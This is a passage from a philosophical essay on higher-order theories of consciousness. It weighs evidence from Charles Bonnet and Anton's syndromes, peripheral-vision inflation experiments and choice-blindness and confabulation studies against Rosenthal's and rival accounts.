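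The second premise is much weaker, and Lau and Brown do not believe it themselves. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed that visual consciousness depends on signals returning to V1, and Block has favoured this view. Lau and Brown think first-order states are more plausibly located in the extrastriate areas, the visual areas beyond V1. Their definition of early sensory areas even includes the fusiform face area, a region of the temporal lobe that responds to faces. If that region is active when a patient hallucinates a face, she has a first-order state by their definition. So the argument shows at most that Block must give up either Lamme's proposal or his own first-order theory.

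Phillips (2020), reviewing *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, reports that Block has chosen to give up the claim that V1 is important. Block replies that the damage to V1 in the reported cases was only partial, and sometimes on only one side of the brain. He adds that even without V1, signals may still travel back and forth among the surviving extrastriate areas, and that these loops may be enough for a conscious first-order state.

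The point about partial damage is not decisive. Each side of V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field, so an intact left side does little to explain a hallucination in the left half. Ashwin and Tsaloumas (2007), one of the reports that Lau and Brown cite, describe hallucinations in the blind half of the field after an occipital stroke. The point about extrastriate areas is better. Lau and Brown object that activity in these areas can also be unconscious, so Block has to say what makes it conscious in these patients. That is a fair demand, but it concerns how a first-order state becomes conscious. It doesn't show that the patients lack first-order states, as they must if their higher-order thoughts are empty.

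Lau and Brown also mention that Silvanto and colleagues (2007) used magnetic stimulation to make a patient experience motion even though the relevant part of V1 was damaged. This is further evidence that V1 is not necessary for visual experience, but it supports Block's reply as much as it supports a higher-order theory.

### What brain imaging shows

Brain imaging suggests that visual areas do produce the hallucinations in the common form of the syndrome. In *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, ffytche and colleagues report that the active visual areas matched what their patients were hallucinating, both during a hallucination and just before it began. One explanation is that the visual cortex becomes overexcitable when the eyes stop sending it information, and starts to generate its own activity.

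Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) studied the timing of this activity in more detail in *How do the blind 'see'*. They recruited five people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, all blind or severely visually impaired from eye disease. Three could report their hallucinations in the scanner. One saw a constant stream of still images, one saw the face of a man she did not know, and one saw distorted black-and-white faces, rotating objects and patterns. The other two had hallucinations that changed several times a second, too fast to report. For comparison, 13 sighted people watched films that imitated the hallucinations, and 11 blind people who did not hallucinate imagined faces, houses, objects and patterns.

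Large parts of the visual system were active in all three groups, but only the people who hallucinated showed a slow build-up of activity before the experience they reported. The build-up was strongest in early visual cortex and weaker in later visual areas. We would not expect this pattern if a higher-order thought had set off the hallucinations without the visual system. It makes more sense if spontaneous activity in early visual cortex spreads to later areas and produces a first-order state much like the one that seeing a face produces.

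The sample was tiny, and none of these people had damage to V1, so the study does not settle what happens in Lau and Brown's patients, whose hallucinations would have to start outside V1. But the findings of ffytche and colleagues make it plausible that extrastriate areas could supply the content, since those areas specialise in faces and objects. Someone who had lost the areas that respond to faces and still hallucinated faces would be a much better example for Lau and Brown.

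A theorist who accepts the fully relational reading can therefore treat typical Charles Bonnet hallucinations as ordinary conscious states. A patient who hallucinates a face is in a visual state that represents a face, and she correctly thinks that she is. She also does not believe that the face is there.

Lau and Brown consider a compromise that points to the same conclusion. On this view, a higher-order state determines how vivid an experience is, and the first-order state it refers to determines the details. Someone with no first-order state would have a sense of seeing something, but nothing in particular. Lau and Brown accept that the compromise implies the patients still have some first-order state, since they can name what they see. It may be a poor one that the higher-order state makes seem more distinct than it is. Lau and Brown's two other examples, from unattended and peripheral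 vision, also involve first-order states that seem too weak to match the experience rather than missing.

### Patients who deny that they are blind

In most cases of Anton's syndrome, the eyes still work, and patients are blind because both sides of the visual cortex, or the pathways leading to it, are damaged. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, a case report from 2026, notes that their pupils may still react to light. Strokes are a prominent cause, and infections or a lack of oxygen can also cause it. The patients deny their blindness or are unaware of it, and many confabulate, meaning they make things up without realising it.

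*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who had had strokes in both occipital lobes. She walked into objects but denied that she had lost her sight, and she invented descriptions of her surroundings. According to Lane and Liang's summary of the literature, other patients explain their failures by saying that the room is too dark or that they are not wearing their glasses.

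Blindness alone does not produce this denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man whose first strokes, also in both occipital lobes, left him able to perceive only light, and he did not deny his loss of sight. Five years later, he suddenly lost his sight again after another stroke, and this time he developed Anton's syndrome. The new stroke presumably damaged something besides his vision.

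It is not clear what that something is. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that the cause is often damage to the white matter of the parietal lobes, which disconnects brain areas. If so, the areas that track whether a person is seeing may never detect that sight is gone. This would resemble the kind of fault Kirkeby-Hinrup had in mind, in which a damaged process produces a false higher-order state.

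### Lane and Liang on radical confabulation

Lane and Liang use Anton's syndrome to argue that Rosenthal's theory does not explain what it is meant to explain. They distinguish two versions of the theory. The two-component version, which requires both a higher-order thought and a first-order state, corresponds to the existence-only reading. The one-component version, which requires only the thought, corresponds to the non-relational reading.

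Lane and Liang find support for both versions in Rosenthal's work. In 1997 he wrote that a higher-order thought cannot make a mental state conscious if the state does not exist. By 2005 he held that there can be something it is like to be in a state with certain qualities "even if no such state occurs". Lane and Liang think the two-component version fits his best examples. A trained wine taster makes finer distinctions among sensations she already has, and even the dental patient has fear and a sensation of vibration.

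Lane and Liang use "radical confabulation" for cases in which there is good reason to think both that a higher-order thought has no target and that the person is having an experience. Invented descriptions alone would not qualify, because a patient may believe she sees a window without having any experience of one. They therefore concentrate on people with Anton's syndrome who also hallucinate. Their main example comes from Swartz and Brust (1984), who described a blind alcoholic man with visual hallucinations during delirium tremens, a severe reaction to alcohol withdrawal. He recognised some of these as hallucinations, but he also believed that his sight had returned, and he described his surroundings.

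Lane and Liang argue that diagnosing someone with hallucinations implies that the person is having experiences. Hallucinations are vivid and immediate, like perceptions. They seem to come from outside, and people do not dismiss them as imagery just because the evidence is against them. If the man had such experiences but no visual states, the two-component version is false.

The difficulty is showing that he had no visual states. Lane and Liang do not say what made him blind. If it was damage to his eyes or optic nerves, his visual cortex could have produced hallucinations, as it does in Charles Bonnet syndrome. To the suggestion that patients mistake visual imagery for sight, they reply that most neurologists reject it because the damage affects the same areas used for imagery. But that is an equally good reason to doubt that a patient with such damage is hallucinating. Evidence that someone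 is having vivid visual hallucinations is also some evidence that part of his visual system still works, so it is hard to establish both halves of their definition in the same person.

They also doubt that activity in a visual cortex cut off from the eyes would count as a mental state, because Rosenthal defines sensory qualities by their role in perception and this activity no longer has one. But as Lane and Liang acknowledge, he requires only that states of that kind once had such a role, as they would have in someone who went blind as an adult.

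People deaf from birth might lack concepts of sound, which makes another of Lane and Liang's examples harder for Rosenthal. About half of deaf people with schizophrenia report hearing voices, including some who were born deaf, and they describe the voices as having a pitch, a loudness and even an accent. Concepts seem to matter less here than in wine tasting, since the voices arrive without training and contradict what the patients believe about their hearing. However, Lane and Liang admit that it is unclear what patients mean by the signs that interpreters translate as "heard" and "voices". They may feel that someone is addressing them without experiencing any sound.

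Lane and Liang do not think switching to the one-component version would help. It is consistent with their examples but gives no reason to expect them. Wishful thinking is one of Rosenthal's standard causes of false higher-order thoughts, yet most blind people know they cannot see, even though they would like to. The version also does not specify what observation would count against it. They think one could just as easily suppose that the experience comes first and the higher-order thoughts respond to it.

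This complaint about the evidence is reasonable, but it is not a reason to think the one-component version is false. A theorist could begin to answer it by predicting that false thoughts of seeing occur when damage affects both vision and the areas that monitor it. The case of the man with two sets of strokes fits that prediction, but it does not show that his false thoughts produced any experience.

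### A false experience or a false belief

For Anton's patients who do not hallucinate, a false belief is the more natural explanation. A patient who says that the room is too dark is explaining why she cannot make things out, which would be strange if she were clearly seeing an imaginary room. *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* describes anosognosia (being unaware of one's own impairment) as unawareness of fundamental changes in one's own conscious states. On that description, the patient has lost her visual experience and has not noticed. Phillips reports that Block draws a similar conclusion from people who deny that one side of their body is paralysed, namely that beliefs about experience can be very different from experience itself.

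Lau and Brown trust people with Charles Bonnet syndrome because these patients' minds are otherwise intact. That reason does not apply to patients with Anton's syndrome, who confabulate and keep claiming to see even after walking into furniture. Their sincerity shows what they believe, but it is much weaker evidence of what they are experiencing.

Rosenthal has a harder time treating the error as only a false belief. Suppose a patient looks towards a blue curtain and says that it is red. His theory requires an actual thought that she is in a particular visual state, so a general conviction that she can see would not give her an experience of red. But when she describes the curtain, she probably has such a thought, and she is unaware of having inferred it from anything. On the non-relational reading, her experience is therefore like seeing red.

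Rosenthal could reply that the patient is guessing without realising it, and that her thought is about the curtain, not about her own seeing. That may be true of some patients. But many of them insist that they can see, and it would be odd if they never thought of themselves as seeing anything in particular. He could also accept that they have visual experiences, which the medical reports don't rule out. But he would then have to attribute vivid visual experiences to people whose behaviour gives little sign of them.

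A scan could help determine whether the patient is hallucinating. If colour areas in her visual cortex became active when she described the curtain, she would probably be in a visual state of some kind. If they stayed inactive, she would probably have no visual state, but the scan could not show whether her false thought came with an experience. That question would require other evidence, such as whether her description of the curtain stayed the same when the doctor stopped giving hints.

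The fully relational reading handles the silent case more easily. It implies that the patient is blind, has no conscious visual state and falsely believes that she has one. She is incorrigible only about her conscious states, so she can be wrong about whether she is having visual experiences at all. This raises the question of how anyone else can be sure that they are having visual experiences.

Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, treats Anton's syndrome as a case in which introspection goes wrong, as perception does in hallucination. She compares it with a philosophical zombie, a being that functions just as a person does but has no experiences. Sydney Shoemaker had argued that if such a being could sincerely believe it had experiences, none of us would know that we have them. Macpherson rejects this inference. She holds that someone who has experiences could know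 that she has them even if she lived among zombies who all falsely believed the same of themselves, because her knowledge does not depend on how reliable such beliefs are in general.

A defender of the fully relational reading can use this answer, since that reading also denies that having the same higher-order thought puts a sighted person and a patient with Anton's syndrome in the same situation. Only the sighted person's thought is about a real visual state. But neither of them can tell which situation she is in by checking whether it seems to her that she is seeing, because it seems so to both.

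## Vision at the edges that seems richer than it is

Healthy people may also be wrong about how much they see. Vision is sharp only at the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina. Towards the edges of the visual field, people see less detail and find it harder to tell colours apart, yet a scene usually seems detailed and colourful all over. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes an experiment in which people explored scenes in virtual reality while a computer removed the colour from everything except the area around their gaze. Some people did not notice the missing colour even when less than 5 percent of the display was in colour.

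The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and his colleagues think that people overestimate the quality of what they see at the edges of their vision and in places they are not attending to, which they call subjective inflation. Lau and Brown cite it, along with Charles Bonnet syndrome, as evidence that an experience can go beyond what the first-order state supports. If they are right, people misrepresent their own vision during ordinary seeing.

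*Inflation versus filling-in*, by Odegaard, Chang and colleagues, distinguishes inflation from filling-in. In filling-in, the brain supplies missing visual content, as it does at the eye's blind spot. A first-order state represents that content, so a person who thinks she is seeing it is right about her own mind. In inflation, the first-order content seems rich to her but may be weak or absent. Only inflation would be the kind of error higher-order theorists are looking for.

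### Sensitivity and criterion

To measure inflation, experimenters have to separate how well people can tell that something is there from how readily they say so. They can do this with signal detection theory, which assumes that each look at a screen produces an internal signal whose strength varies, even when the screen shows only visual noise, like television static. A faint pattern raises the average strength. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the averages with and without the pattern, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength at which a person starts to say that she sees the pattern.

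Suppose a woman has a sensitivity of 1 at both the centre and the edge of her vision. At the centre, her criterion is one unit above the noise average, which is also the average strength when a pattern is present. She therefore reports 50 percent of the patterns (hits), and she reports a pattern on 16 percent of the trials without one (false alarms). At the edge, her criterion is only half a unit above the noise average, so hits rise to 69 percent and false alarms to 31 percent. If half of the trials have a pattern, she reports one on 33 percent of trials at the centre and 50 percent at the edge.

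Her sensitivity is still the same in both places, as this formula shows:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. At the centre, d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1, and at the edge it is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. She reports seeing more at the edge, but she is no better at telling a pattern from noise there.

### Reporting more with the same sensitivity

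Rahnev, Maniscalco and Graves (2011), in *Attention induces conservative subjective biases in visual perception*, looked for this pattern in unattended vision. An arrow pointed along one diagonal of a screen, and then four patches of noise appeared in the corners for about a third of a second. The patches on either diagonal could contain faint stripes. A second arrow told people which diagonal to judge. It agreed with the first on 70 percent of trials, which gave people a reason to attend where the first one pointed. The experimenters made the stripes fainter on the attended diagonal until people were equally sensitive to stripes on both. People reported stripes more often on the unattended diagonal, whether or not there were any.

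Paying people for accurate answers and telling them after each trial whether they were right did not remove the difference. In another experiment, the stripes were always present, and people judged which way they tilted and rated how visible the tilt was. When people were equally sensitive to the tilt of attended and unattended stripes, they gave the unattended ones higher ratings. When the two had equal contrast, people rated the unattended stripes higher only if they were faint, and at the highest contrast they rated the attended ones higher. So inattention does not generally make things seem clearer.

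Solovey, Graney and Lau (2014), in *A decisional account of subjective inflation of visual perception at the periphery*, compared the centre of vision with a point 12 degrees away, a little more than the width of a fist at arm's length. Four people each completed 2,160 trials, and a pattern was present at each place half of the time. They were about equally sensitive in both places, but they reported a pattern on about 60 percent of trials at the edge and 40 percent at the centre. In a later experiment with seven people, a tone after each wrong answer about the edge did not significantly reduce the bias toward reporting a pattern there.

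Because the pattern was there half of the time, these results mean that people under-reported it at the centre about as much as they over-reported it at the edge. Rahnev and colleagues likewise describe attention as making people more cautious. But caution about the centre would not explain why the edges seem rich.

Knotts, Odegaard and colleagues (2019), including Rosenthal, reviewed the evidence and used it to address a long dispute. Block thinks people experience more detail than they can report, while his opponents think experience is as sparse as the reports. On the inflation account, experience is sparse but seems rich.

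The review also describes a driving-simulator study in which people more readily reported a particular colour on a pedestrian's shirt when they were paying less attention. The effect disappeared when people learned which colour to report only after seeing the pedestrian. The reviewers think this counts against a simple bias towards confirming expectations. But expecting to see a colour could easily produce an effect that appears only when people know which colour to look for.

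### Three explanations for the same numbers

Two changes other than a laxer criterion would produce exactly the same hits and false alarms as in the example.

| What differs at the edge | Noise average | Pattern average | Standard deviation | Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same as the centre) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Laxer criterion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
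| Stronger signals | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Noisier signals | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 69% | 31% |

Signals might be stronger at the edge if the visual system filled in some of the pattern, even on trials without one. They might instead be noisier, varying twice as much as at the centre, in which case the experimenters have raised the pattern's contrast to keep sensitivity equal. In both cases the woman uses the same criterion as at the centre.

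Rahnev and colleagues favour the explanation that signals are noisier without attention. In their best-fitting model, attention roughly halves the variation in the signal, and people use one criterion for both diagonals. Solovey and colleagues similarly estimate that the signal's standard deviation at the centre is 0.7 times that at the edge, perhaps because fewer neurons process the edge. As this explanation predicts, the bias disappeared when they made the pattern at the edge eight times larger instead of raising its contrast, but a direct statistical comparison of the two conditions was inconclusive. The shared criterion is also controversial, and *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* traces how the idea spread from earlier work that later drew criticism.

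If signals are noisier, a false alarm may involve no error about one's own mind. On that trial, the woman's signal really was strong. If a signal that strong amounts to a perception of stripes, she was right that she was seeing stripes, and the error was in how her visual system represented the screen.

Her mistake may instead be to trust a strong signal at the edge as much as an equally strong one at the centre. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) propose that the brain estimates how noisy a perception is partly from how noisy such perceptions usually are. If it expects the wrong amount of noise at the edges, it will misjudge how reliable vision is there. That would be a higher-order error, but not quite the kind Rosenthal has in mind, because someone can be wrong about how far to trust a perception of stripes and still be right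 that it is a perception of stripes.

Lau and Brown cite a brain-imaging study as evidence that the first-order states are too weak to explain the reports. People were more confident when activity in brain areas that direct attention was low, even though they were no more accurate and average activity in early visual areas was no higher. But signals can vary more without having a higher average, and an occasional very strong signal would be enough to produce extra reports.

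### Whether the criterion affects experience

According to *An embarrassment of richnesses*, defenders of inflation usually think that people who wrongly report stripes have an illusory experience of stripes. In *Deflating inflation*, Abid (2019) argues that the experiments do not show this. A laxer criterion might change how things look, or only what people judge after looking. Solovey and colleagues take the bias to be perceptual because it persists despite feedback, but Abid replies that superstitions also persist despite contrary evidence. Schneider and Komlos (2008), in *Attention biases decisions but does not alter appearance*, had reached a similar conclusion about the claim that attention changes how things look.

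Abid also argues that the laxer criterion is no evidence about people's experience if they apply it after perceiving, and that if it is part of perception, inflation seems no different from filling-in. A higher-order theorist can deny that these are the only options, because a higher-order state might misdescribe a first-order state without changing it. But as Abid points out, using a higher-order theory to connect these measurements to experience assumes what the experiments are supposed to support.

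*Defending subjective inflation* argues by inference to the best explanation that inflation may help explain why the whole visual field seems rich when vision at the edges is so limited. Lau and Brown ask what could count as evidence of a change in experience if more frequent reports together with higher visibility ratings do not. The ratings are the better evidence, because a report that stripes appeared is about the screen, while a visibility rating is about how clearly the person saw them. But the ratings also depend on a criterion, because people have to decide how clear is clear enough for a high rating. Rahnev and colleagues explain the higher ratings with the same model, in which noisier signals cross the threshold for a high rating more often.

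### Confidence at the edges

If people overestimated their peripheral vision, they would probably be overconfident about it. Odegaard, Chang and colleagues found that people were more confident in their wrong answers about a peripheral pattern when other patterns crowded it. But as Beatson and colleagues point out, this experiment did not compare peripheral with central vision.

In *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, Matteo Toscani and colleagues asked people to judge the tilt of one patch at the centre of vision and another 30 degrees away, and then to say which judgement was more likely to be right. Even when the two judgements were equally accurate, people tended to choose the central one. They were attending to both places, however, and Toscani and colleagues suggest that inflation may still be important where people are not attending.

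Recent work by defenders of inflation supports this division. In an abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025), Brian Odegaard's group reported testing people on a display extending 40 degrees to either side. People made more false alarms at unattended places, even after the experimenters told them about the bias. But when performance was equal, their confidence fell with distance from the centre, which the group acknowledges challenges its theory. In the same session, Luhe Li and Michael Landy reported that people betting on where a briefly flashed blob had appeared allowed for the increase in noise towards the edge of their vision almost as an ideal observer would.

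Confidence also depends on the task. In *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi had people identify scenes as deserts, beaches, mountains or forests from only the central part or only the surroundings. When accuracy was equal, people were more confident when they saw only the surroundings. Beatson and colleagues think people's confidence reflects what peripheral vision is good at, which includes recognising a scene but not judging fine tilt.

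So people do not generally seem to overrate their peripheral vision, and the best remaining evidence for inflation is the laxer criterion they use for things they are not attending to. But underconfidence does not show that the edges look poor, because if confidence can differ from experience, as Abid argues, people might doubt their judgement about a patch that looks perfectly clear to them.

### When the centre spreads outwards

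Beatson and colleagues think that perception itself also makes the edges seem richer. One of their main examples is the uniformity illusion. If a person stares for several seconds at a display whose centre and surroundings differ, for example in colour or orientation, the surroundings may come to look like the centre.

After-effects can show what her visual system registers during the illusion. Staring at tilted lines makes the lines seen next seem tilted the other way. The review describes a 2018 study by Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues, which found that this after-effect depended on the real orientation of the surrounding lines, not the one people reported during the illusion. That looks like a mismatch between what early visual areas registered and what people reported. But later visual areas may have represented the reported orientation, in which case people's higher-order thoughts could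 have been accurate about that state.

A 2026 study by Otten and colleagues supports this possibility for colour and size. Once the surroundings seemed to match the centre, the experimenters changed the centre to match the real surroundings, making the whole display uniform. Many people went on seeing the surroundings as they had during the illusion, and this affected their attempts to reproduce the colour or size they saw. A tendency to answer "uniform" would not explain why they still saw a difference.

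Knowledge about objects can also affect peripheral perception. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey tend to make it slightly blue, apparently because they expect bananas to be yellow. Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026) found that such errors were larger for objects 10 degrees from the centre of vision. If expectations change the colour that the visual system represents, a person who thinks she is seeing yellow is right about her visual state, even when the picture is grey.

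### What an experiment would have to measure

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to keep sensitivity equal and measure the visual signal on each trial, since an average can hide a few strong signals. It would also need to measure how a patch looks, which experimenters could do by having people adjust a second patch until the two look alike, and to vary the rewards for hits and false alarms, to see how much of the difference comes from people's willingness to say yes.

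The most informative trials would be those in which people reported stripes when there were none. If their visual areas responded much as they do to real stripes, the first-order state would explain the report. If their visual areas responded as they do to plain noise, the explanation would depend on how people adjusted the second patch. A higher-order error would be the most natural explanation if they adjusted it to show faint stripes, but if they left it plain, the report probably came from a decision about what to say. The adjustment would be an imperfect measure, because people's memory of what they had just reported might influence it.

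The fully relational reading would have a problem only if the visual response were plain and the match were striped. Its defenders would then have to say that people who carefully reproduced the faint stripes had no conscious experience of them.

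## Mistakes about one's own choices, reasons and attitudes

People also have beliefs about their own choices, reasons and attitudes, such as which face they find attractive, why they bought one thing rather than another, and what they believed last week. Psychologists have shown that healthy people are often wrong about such things and still explain themselves fluently. These explanations are confabulations, like the descriptions some blind patients give of rooms they cannot see.

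Lane and Liang list confabulation among the cases Rosenthal discusses in response to the problem of higher-order thoughts without targets. If people who confabulate a preference or a reason are aware of themselves as being in states they are not in, then false consciousness occurs in everyday life.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of these cases it was the photograph the participant had rejected. The experimenter had hidden a card with the opposite face behind each picture, and covered the original with a sleeve while sliding the hidden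 card across the table.

People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26 percent if we include people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some reasons fit only the new face, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Others fit only the original, such as a smile when the new face was solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

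Later studies replicated the effect. In Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, 80 new participants noticed 27.5 percent of the swaps. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, extended the method to jam and tea, secretly switching the contents of the containers before people sampled their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

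Politeness cannot fully explain why people don't mention a swap. Some may have noticed it and been too polite to say so, but Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still miss false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it.

### What a guided interview brings back

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and one change. After one of each student's three swapped choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to recall the moment of choice and picture the two faces again. The interviewer asked how the student had chosen, never why, and did not mention any features of the faces.

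Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 percent) after an interview and 16 of 48 (33 percent) without one, including swaps they recognised only at the end of the experiment. They noticed 8 of 25 and 5 of 48 immediately. The long delay should have made detection harder, so Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the memory of the chosen face "has not faded, it is simply not summoned up". They suggest that without an interview, people simply comment on the photograph in front of them.

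The interviewer knew which photographs were wrong and could have conveyed this through tone or manner. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer had not given hints about the faces, but a transcript does not capture everything. Still, the difference is large, and repeatedly picturing the faces would be an ordinary way to improve recall.

They also conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable. This does not follow, because a student might remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about what attracted her to it. They suggest comparing the descriptions with recordings of eye movements. The recordings could confirm which face a student looked at first, but not why she made her choice.

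The interviews show that many people who defend the wrong face could have remembered the right one. They make this mistake because they do not consult their memory, so it need not involve a false awareness of any state they are in at the time.

### Explaining a choice by the wrong cause

Choice blindness research followed up an older claim by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They gave reasons such as the knit, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them.

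In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs that might later bring a certain answer to mind. Students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight word pairs, the expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mothers used Tide.

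Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out a plausible cause. Their best evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which people made four judgements about someone and estimated how much various factors had influenced each one. Observers who had only a general description of the factors made the same estimates.

| Judgement | Agreement between participants and observers | Accuracy of participants |
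|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. The participants were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate about it (0.98). The participants seem to have had no special knowledge of what had influenced them. But the correlations compare group averages, which could hide some individuals who did know.

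Nisbett and Wilson do not extend their scepticism to mental states themselves. They accept that a person knows what her current sensations are and knows more than an observer does about her emotions, evaluations and plans. They think people confuse this private knowledge with access to the processes that produce such states. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a related objection to sceptical uses of the stockings study by distinguishing the causes of a decision from the process of deciding. A shopper can be wrong about why she prefers the pair on the right and still be right that she prefers it.

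### Knowing one's own mind by interpreting it

Peter Carruthers, the former higher-order theorist, draws the more radical conclusion that people learn about their own thoughts and attitudes much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. In his article for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge* (2011), he says the difference is that people have some extra evidence in their own case, including their inner speech and visual imagery. A man who finds himself silently rehearsing an apology may take this as a sign that he regrets what he did. Carruthers calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory. If it is right, confabulation results when ordinary self-interpretation goes wrong.

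Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, cite Carruthers for the view that shoppers in the stockings study attributed to themselves a judgement of quality that they had not made before choosing. This would be an error about a mental state, not only about its cause. But the study does not show when the judgement occurred. A shopper who reached the last pair may have judged that it had a finer knit, perhaps because she saw it last. Her judgement would be false, since the pairs were identical, but she would be right that she had made it.

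Errors like these also do not show that people always rely on interpretation to know their own minds. Someone who infers why she chose a pair of stockings may still know without inference that she wants to go home. Strijbos and de Bruin note much controversy about how far the findings generalise.

A defender of direct self-knowledge might say that the interpretation is unconscious, and that a person's knowledge of her own thoughts is still direct, just as seeing a tree is direct despite the processing in the visual system. Carruthers replies that the traditional view holds that people know their own thoughts in a different way from other people's, and unconscious interpretation in both cases would undermine that claim.

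Rosenthal can accept Carruthers's view here, because he requires only that a higher-order thought seem direct, even if it rests on unconscious inference. So an error that comes from self-interpretation can still count as false consciousness. Carruthers's theory would also explain how such errors arise, since a person could misinterpret herself without noticing that she was interpreting anything.

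### A false awareness or a false story

A person who is falsely aware of an attitude seems to herself, at that moment, to have an attitude that she does not have. A person with a false story about an attitude is wrong about where it came from, or about what she thought earlier. To count as false awareness, an error should meet four conditions:

- It is about the state itself, such as what she prefers, and not about what caused it.
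- It is about her state at that moment, not an earlier one.
- Her awareness of the state does not seem to her to come from inference or from what someone has told her.
- There is evidence of her actual state that does not depend on what she says.

Most of these errors could probably meet the condition about inference. Nisbett and Wilson admit that explaining oneself does not feel like judging what is plausible, and that people often seem to have direct access to their reasons. The other conditions distinguish the studies more clearly. The table includes two studies by other researchers that Nisbett and Wilson review.

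| Study | What people may have got wrong | About the state itself? | About their state at the time? | Evidence apart from what they said? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped faces, jams and teas | What they had chosen, and why | Partly | No | Yes, of the original choice |
| Identical stockings | Why they chose a pair | No | No | Only for the group |
| Word pairs | Why a brand came to mind | No | No | Only for the group |
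| Essays against one's own opinion | What they had believed a week before | Yes | No | Yes, their earlier answers |
| Electric shocks | How much the shocks hurt | Yes | Possibly | Weak |

Bem and McConnell had people write essays arguing against their own views. Those who felt free to refuse tended to move towards the position they had defended, but they reported that they had held the new opinion all along. They misremembered their old opinion, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about the opinion they held when they answered.

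The swapped photographs are a less clear case, because a participant who says she chose the dark-haired face may also think she prefers it now. That thought could misrepresent her present attitude, but she may well find the dark-haired woman attractive while looking at the photograph, and her preference may have changed. Strijbos and de Bruin argue that describing one's own mind can shape it, so whether a description is correct depends partly on what the person goes on to do. If the participant went on preferring the dark-haired face, her explanation of her choice would still be false, but her claim to prefer that face could be true.

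One could show people both photographs again and ask them to choose. If they returned to the blonde after confidently defending the other face, their preference had probably not changed, though seeing the two faces together might have changed it back.

Someone sampling the grapefruit jam might be aware of herself as tasting cinnamon and apple, a mismatch like that of the woman looking at the green leaf. Or she might be aware of the bitter taste but fail to compare it with the earlier one. Unnoticed changes in a picture raise the same difficulty. A person who praised the sweetness of a bitter jam while eating it would be a much better example of false awareness.

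The electric shock experiment comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it. They told some that the research was very important and others only that the experimenter was curious. The second group had less reason to accept the shocks, and Zimbardo proposed that they justified their decision by deciding that the shocks were not so painful. This group learned faster than the first and had weaker skin responses, a measure of arousal, but did not report significantly less pain.

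If the shocks did hurt less, these people may have been wrong about how much pain they were in. But skin responses also change with anxiety and effort, so perhaps the second group was calmer but in just as much pain. The ratings might also have missed a small difference. Still, Nisbett and Wilson found that most experiments of this kind changed people's behaviour or bodily responses without changing their reports.

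### What a defender of the fully relational reading can accept

The fully relational reading makes people incorrigible only about their conscious states, so someone who accepts it can agree that people are often wrong about what they chose, what caused the choice and what they used to think. The evidence is strongest for these errors, but they count very little against the reading.

A shopper might have a single higher-order thought, "I prefer this pair because of its knit". If the whole thought had to be accurate, being wrong about the knit's role would prevent her preference from being conscious, which is absurd. But a defender of the accuracy requirement can apply it only to the preference, since the claim about its cause is a separate part of the thought. Wilberg's feature-by-feature version gives the same result.

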